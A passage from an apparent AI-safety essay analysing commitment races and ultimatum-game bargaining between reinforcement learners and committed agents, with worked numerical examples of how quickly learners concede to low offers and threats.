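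Some learners can observe more about the other player. The Q-learning proposers in Zheng and colleagues' study saw the responder's last threshold. A language model can read an announcement, so it may give in to a threat that nobody has carried out, or to a bluff. In this respect, language models are closer to Kokotajlo's agents than simple reinforcement learners are.

How quickly a learner gives in to low offers depends on its rule and its history. With equal starting propensities, Roth and Erev's responder took about 200 rounds to reach the point of accepting half of all offers of 1. If 1,000 rounds of equal splits have instead left it with propensities totalling 20,000, spread evenly over thresholds from 1 to 20, it needs about 74,000 rounds to reach the same point, because the threshold of 1 gains at most 1 unit per round. Meanwhile, the proposer earns less than the 20 per round it would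 get from equal splits. A proposer facing this kind of learner therefore does better by arriving early in ordinary clock time, before experience has made the learner's habits hard to change. A Q-learner with a constant learning rate gives more weight to recent payoffs, so a long history of equal splits doesn't protect it in the same way.

Kokotajlo is most worried about rare disputes with very high stakes, in which a learner has no time to learn. It would act on habits from earlier and probably smaller disputes. Clifton notes that trained systems may rely on a complex network of rules of thumb that a utility function does not easily capture, so they are not guaranteed to give the best response. But DiGiovanni points to evidence that some reinforcement-learning algorithms favour behaviour like that of causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action that will cause the best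 results from now on. Such an agent gives in to a commitment it cannot change. The evidence comes from problems in which others predict the agent's choice, so it bears only indirectly on bargaining.

A learner's refusals also have to last as it keeps learning. They don't if the proposer always offers 1, even when the learner refuses only some of the time. A responder that learns from payoffs will keep following Yudkowsky's rule only if proposers respond to refusals with better offers and the responder gives those later offers enough weight.

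Proposers that learn by trial and error also learn slowly from this rule. Suppose a responder considers 20 out of 40 fair and accepts offers of 16 with a probability one percentage point below 5/6. A proposer that offers 16 then averages 19.76, compared with 20 from an equal split. A proposer that knows the rule and reasons from it would split equally because of that difference. But each offer of 16 earns the proposer either 24 or 0, so a learner would need nearly 6,000 such offers before the gap reached two standard errors. If the responder accepted only half of these offers, nine would be enough. Proposers learn much faster from the stricter policy, but against one that never learns and always offers 16, the responder would average 8 per round instead of about 13.

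Refusals can also become permanent because learning stops. Once developers fix a trained system's parameters, it may keep refusing offers it learned to refuse, even if accepting them would now pay more. It then satisfies the third condition without having decided to bind itself. If two systems trained with different partners later meet, their standards for an acceptable offer could be incompatible, as in Kokotajlo's example, even though neither took part in a race.

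### Poor racers and easy targets

The argument is less convincing as a prediction of how AI systems will behave towards each other if those systems are learners. A learner does not foresee the advantage of committing first, so it has no reason to rush. Two learners that make incompatible demands can also escape the deadlock, whereas two committed agents would stay in it forever. Suppose a proposer offers 16 while a responder insists on 24, and both are short-sighted Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.1. If each starts with estimates from past play of 24 for its present demand and 16 for giving way, the estimate for the demand falls below 16 after four failures.

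The same flexibility makes learners the easiest targets for a committer. Kokotajlo writes that an agent has the strongest incentive to make exploitative commitments when it is confident that the others are consequentialists. Learners that keep exploring eventually make the same concessions as consequentialists. A committer that meets only learners does not risk a permanent clash, and its main loss is the income it misses while they adapt.

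The case for learners as targets is stronger when a committer can meet the same learner many times. Learners then reward commitment, so they can give other agents a reason to join the race even though they don't start it. As more agents commit, more of them will meet other committers.

The people who build the agents could also race to commit. Clifton notes that human overseers, as well as AI systems, may want to make commitments early. A developer can do this by making an agent learn slowly. In the example above, a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.01 holds out for 41 failures instead of four. Against a faster learner, it gets its 24 after four lost rounds. If both developers choose the slower rate, their agents earn nothing for 41 rounds before either gives way.
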